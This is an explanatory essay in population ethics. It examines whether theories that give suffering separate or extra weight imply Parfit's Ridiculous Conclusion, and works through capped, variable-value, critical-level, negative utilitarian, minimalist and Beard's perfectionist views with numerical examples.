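If a theory does not count suffering separately, suffering cannot lead it to the Ridiculous Conclusion, because the suffering in a good life matters only as part of that life's overall value. If the theory does count suffering separately, and the good in the same life cannot outweigh it, every extra life that contains suffering makes the outcome worse. If this badness adds up without limit, enough excellent lives will be worse than ten billion average ones. On the capped theory, the good in an extra life can outweigh its suffering only until the value of quantity reaches its limit. Parfit repairs the theory by no longer counting the suffering in extra good lives separately.

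### Theories that count only whole lives

Many theories in population ethics use a single number for each person, lifetime well-being, which already reflects any suffering in that person's life. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2022) defines several theories this way, including the Total and Average Principles, which both favour Parfit's larger population.

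Variable-value views, which Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, work like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. In Yew-Kwang Ng's version, we multiply average well-being by a number that depends on population size and never falls as the population grows. If this multiplier has an upper limit, the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

Such a view resembles the capped theory but does not imply the Ridiculous Conclusion. Suppose the multiplier equals the population size up to ten billion and then stops rising. Ten billion people at level 10 score 100 billion, and any larger population at level 50 scores 500 billion. The limit applies to net well-being, so the suffering in extra lives stops subtracting value when the happiness in them stops adding it, whereas the capped theory limits only the value of happiness.

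Variable-value views have a different problem, the Sadistic Conclusion. Bossert and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, any view in a broad class implies this conclusion if it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Take ten billion people at level 100 and a variable-value view with the same multiplier. Adding one person at level −10 barely changes the average, but adding ten billion people at level 1 lowers it to 50.5, so the view favours adding the miserable person. McMahan's view may also imply the Sadistic Conclusion.

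Critical-level views add up how far each life's well-being is above or below a fixed critical level, so a life makes the outcome better only if it is above that level. As *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) explains, a positive critical level avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because lives barely worth living then make things worse. Whether the larger population in our example is worse depends on the level. If it is 5, each person at level 50 adds 45, and the larger population is better. If it is 60, ten billion people at level 10 score −500 billion, and each person at level 50 subtracts 10, so more than 50 billion people at level 50 would be worse than ten billion at level 10. This matches Parfit's ranking but not his reason for it, since these lives need not contain any suffering. A critical level of 60 is hard to believe in any case, because it implies that creating people with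 very good lives is bad.

Bossert and colleagues cover both kinds of view with one formula. The value of n people who all live at level a is

f(n) × (a − γ)

where f is the multiplier and γ is a reference level. On a critical-level view, f rises in proportion to the population. With γ at 60, people at level 50 are worse than ten billion at level 10 only if f is more than five times as large for them, since (60 − 10) / (60 − 50) = 5. If f has a limit below that, the larger population is always better. In this case, a limit on the value of numbers prevents the ranking that Parfit's limit produced.

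### Giving suffering extra weight

A theory can also give suffering within a life more weight than an equal amount of happiness. Simon Beard, in *Perfectionism and the Repugnant Conclusion*, compares two populations of the same size. Each person in P has 110 units of good things and 10 of bad things, for a level of 100. Each person in Q has 95 units of good things and no bad things, for a level of 95. Beard points out that someone who gives extra importance to bad things could think P worse than Q, although everyone in P is better off.

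Suppose bad things count k times as much as good things. Here k must be a moral weight, since the 10 units already measure how bad the suffering is for the person. A life in P then contributes 110 − 10k, and a life in Q contributes 95.

| k | Value of each life in P | How large P must be to beat Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | The same size is enough |
| 2 | 90 | More than 1.06 times as large |
| 5 | 60 | More than 1.58 times as large |
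| 10 | 10 | More than 9.5 times as large |
| 11 | 0 | No size is enough |
| 12 | −10 | No size is enough, and each extra life makes P worse |

If P and Q are the same size, P is worse once k exceeds 1.5. When k is below 11, each life in P adds some value, so a large enough P is better than Q. When k is 10, a P nine times as large as Q is worse, which arguably fits Parfit's phrase "some much larger", but a slightly larger P would be better than Q. When k is above 11, adding people to P only makes it worse, even without a limit on anything.

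The people in P are only slightly better off than those in Q, whereas Parfit's larger population is far better off than the smaller one. We could widen the gap by putting Q at level 20, and the threshold would still be 11, because it is the ratio of good to bad in a P life. In general, a life with g units of good and s units of bad makes the outcome worse when k is greater than g/s.

This is a problem even for modest weights, because the Ridiculous Conclusion requires only that *some* much larger population be worse. Suppose k is 2 and each person in a population has 300 units of good and 200 of bad. These people are at level 100, like the people in P, but each contributes 300 − 400 = −100. If a life can contain enough of both, any weight above 1 leads to a conclusion of this kind. A modest weight can still avoid Parfit's version, because he describes lives in which happiness and other good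 things "greatly" outweigh the suffering. A weight of 2 counts a life as bad only when the suffering is more than half as great as the good.

### Negative utilitarian and minimalist views

Other views don't let happiness outweigh suffering at all. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) defines classical negative utilitarianism as the view that the best outcome is the one with the least total ill-being. If ill-being includes every episode of suffering, this view implies the Ridiculous Conclusion whenever the larger population contains more suffering than the smaller one. The view also implies that we should painlessly end all sentient life if we can, which many philosophers regard as a decisive objection.

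Minimalist views define welfare as the absence of something bad, such as frustration or craving. On these views, happiness can matter because it relieves or prevents suffering, but it has no further value that could offset suffering elsewhere. A minimalist can therefore object to Parfit's description of the larger population, since happiness cannot make a life with intense suffering very good.

But we can rewrite the case in minimalist terms with the earlier example, in which ten billion people each spend a year in intense pain and everyone in a larger population spends a day in it. If the people in the larger population have no other problems, each of them is much better off by minimalist standards. If suffering adds up across people, a large enough population of them is still worse.

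Defenders of minimalist views usually discuss other conclusions, but two of their arguments apply here. One is that failing to create happy people is not bad in itself. It may seem bad because happy people usually help others, and we find it hard to set this aside when imagining isolated lives. This argument helps explain why a minimalist would not regret the absence of the larger population. It helps less with comparing the two outcomes, because in one people suffer for a year each, and in the other nobody suffers for more than a day.

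The other argument is that views on which happiness can offset suffering have worse implications. The total view implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which any number of excellent lives would be worse than any number of terrible lives accompanied by enough lives barely worth living. Those barely worthwhile lives could even be "rollercoaster lives", each with unbearable suffering and just enough bliss to offset it. Minimalist views avoid this, although some imply that adding many terrible lives can be an improvement if it slightly reduces the suffering of enough other people. The comparison seriously challenges the total view, but it does not show that the Ridiculous Conclusion is acceptable. Someone who rejects both conclusions can look for a third theory, as Parfit did.

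### Compensation between people and within a life

Much of the intuitive support for giving priority to suffering comes from cases where some people suffer and others are happy. Wolf (2004), in *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?*, imagines six billion destitute people and two policies. Policy A would give all of them good lives, while Policy B would leave them as they are and add many blissfully happy people. Wolf thinks B would be a mistake, and he builds a theory around what he calls the Misery Principle: we should respond to misery by helping the people who are miserable, not by adding happy people to counterbalance it.

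Wolf draws on Parfit's Claim about Compensation, that benefits to one person cannot compensate for another person's burdens. Wolf's theory ranks outcomes first by how much ill-being they contain, and uses well-being only to break ties. Wolf accepts that no world ranks above an empty one when they are compared by ill-being alone.

Whether this theory implies the Ridiculous Conclusion depends on what ill-being is, which Wolf deliberately leaves open. If it means having a bad life, nobody in Parfit's larger population has any, and the theory ranks that population higher because of its greater well-being. If it includes every episode of suffering, a large enough population of excellent lives is worse. The two policies don't support this second reading, because the people in misery and the people who are happy are different people. Wolf quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who denies that pleasure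 can outweigh pain, above all when one person has the pleasure and someone else has the pain. Someone could accept only the claim about different people.

Mogensen sets out an argument about different people that reaches a very strong result. It has two main premises:

- Some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- Any number of good lives can be outweighed by enough lives that are not worth living, even if only just.

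Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

If one tortured life were no worse than some number of mildly bad lives, say a thousand, then two tortured lives would be no worse than two thousand, and so on. This contradicts the premise about tortured lives, so even one tortured life must be worse than any number of mildly bad ones. Enough mildly bad lives would outweigh any population of good lives, and one tortured life is worse than all of those mildly bad lives. So one tortured life outweighs any number of good lives, however good they are.

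Mogensen does not endorse this result, which seems to make human extinction desirable. One way to avoid it is to hold that some lives are so good that they can justify any number of lives only just not worth living. Mogensen also doubts that Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, supports the result. The city is using the child, and that may be why we sympathise with the citizens who leave. When Mogensen imagines the child in a distant country, with the city's happiness no longer depending on her suffering, the intuition goes away.

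Mogensen's argument concerns lives that are bad as a whole, so even if it succeeds, it does not lead to the Ridiculous Conclusion. It bears on the Absurd Conclusion, where a few people have such lives. We could try to argue similarly that no amount of happiness within a single life can make up for some kinds of agony. But if nothing could make up for the agony *for the person who suffers it*, the life would not be worth living, so it could not belong to Parfit's larger population. To reach the Ridiculous Conclusion this way, a theory must hold that happiness makes up for suffering from the person's own point of view but not morally.

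### Beard's defence

Beard defends a view of this kind that begins with Parfit's Perfectionism, which gives priority to the best things in life. Beard argues that Perfectionism alone does not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The biblical figure Job enjoyed the best things in life and then suffered so much that his life as a whole might have been barely worth living. A vast population of people like Job could have more of the best things, both in total and per person, than a smaller population with excellent lives.

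Beard adds that bad things have an impersonal badness beyond their effect on the person's welfare. Enough bad things outweigh any amount of ordinary good things, such as minor pleasures. Bad things and the best things in life can each outweigh the other if there are enough of them. Suppose someone takes a quiet walk knowing that it will bring on a mild headache, and for her the two exactly balance. On Beard's view, the world may still be worse than if she had stayed at home. One reason Beard gives is that a person in pain has a claim to relief, and leaving that claim unmet is a kind of injustice. Another is that suffering may destroy meaning in a life.

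On this combined view, lives barely worth living either lack the best things or contain too many bad things, so no number of them is better than a large population with excellent lives. But the claim that suffering is especially bad seems to directly imply the Ridiculous Conclusion, an objection Beard discusses at length.

Beard first rewords the conclusion to match Parfit's later statement of the Repugnant Conclusion. In the new version, some much larger population would be worse than "many people" with "some high quality of life", even though everyone in the larger population has a much higher quality of life. This version is broader because it drops the figure of ten billion, today's average quality of life, and the explanation about suffering. A critical-level view with a very high critical level could imply it without giving suffering any separate weight.

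According to Beard, the conclusion seems ridiculous because of three claims:

- Lives that are better for the people who live them should not be worse than lives that are worse for them.
- Adding good lives should not make a population worse.
- Both of these claims are stronger when the lives are of high quality.

If the combined view is right, P and Q are a counterexample to the claim about better lives. Beard replies that insisting that P must be better begs the question, because the view distinguishes a life's moral value from its welfare. Perfectionists also have to make this distinction. In population R, everyone is at level 100, with 100 units of good things but none of the best things. In S, everyone is at level 95, with 110 units of good things, including some of the best, and 15 of bad things. Perfectionism ranks S above R even though everyone in S is worse off.

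Beard makes a similar reply about adding good lives. If benefiting people can make an outcome worse, as Perfectionists accept, it may also be worse to create someone whose life is good for them. A Perfectionist could answer that the best things can only raise a life's value above its welfare, so adding a good life is never bad. But then it might be good to create people whose lives are bad for them, if they enjoy enough of the best things. Beard's view avoids this implication because the bad things in such lives count for more.

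These are good replies to Parfit, who was drawn to Perfectionism, though Beard quotes him as saying it seemed "at times crazy". They have less force against a total utilitarian, who ranks R above S and P above Q. The charge of begging the question is also weaker than it looks, because any counterexample relies on a judgement that the theory denies, and we still have to decide whether the judgement or the theory is more credible.

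Beard reports that Parfit responded to an early draft by accepting this interpretation of his conclusion and endorsing the approach. Beard does not say that Parfit accepted the combined view.

### Quality of life and welfare

Beard finds the claim about high-quality lives "far more compelling" and answers it by separating quality of life from welfare. In Beard's sense, quality also reflects the impersonal value of the best things and the impersonal badness of bad things. On the combined view, lives with higher welfare can be worse only if their quality is lower. Since everyone in the larger population has a higher quality of life, Beard concludes that the view does not imply the Ridiculous Conclusion.

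This works only because a life's "quality" now includes whatever makes it morally better or worse. On that definition, almost any theory could avoid the conclusion in the same way. For example, a defender of the capped theory could say that, above the limit, extra lives that contain suffering are not really of high quality.

In 1984, Parfit used "the quality of life" differently, as the broadest way of describing how well off someone is, broader than happiness or standard of living. When he states a principle for populations of equal size, he treats being "worse off" and having "a lower quality of life" as the same thing. In that sense, people in P have a higher quality of life than people in Q.

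The combined view does imply the Ridiculous Conclusion in Parfit's sense. Imagine people who each have 150 units of ordinary good things, 5 of the best things in life and 15 of bad things. This puts them at level 140, and we can suppose that is far above today's average. If the best things offset the impersonal badness of bad things one for one, each life has a balance of −10, and on Beard's view no amount of ordinary good can make up for enough of this badness. The balance for ten billion average people is fixed, so a large enough population of these much better lives would have a lower balance and must be worse.

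Beard says we could drop the claim that enough bad things outweigh any amount of ordinary good. But if values add up in the usual way, that claim follows from the rest of the view. Enough of the best things are worth more than any amount of ordinary good, and enough bad things outweigh those best things, so enough bad things also outweigh any amount of ordinary good.

A better defence would deny that a life with more bad things than best things can go so well. In a note on a related problem, Beard similarly suggests that a life full of both is barely worth living if the bad things prevail. Extending this suggestion to all lives would rule out the example, but it would also tie welfare back to the impersonal values that Beard wants to keep separate from it. Beard admits it "remains challenging" to find a theory of quality that supports all these judgements.

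The combined view gives the right answer when the best things in life are what make up for the suffering. If each person in the example had 30 units of the best things instead of 5, the balance would be +15, and the larger population would be better. But the view implies Parfit's conclusion if it gives the wrong answer for even one imaginable population, and in the lives he describes, ordinary happiness can make up for much of the suffering.
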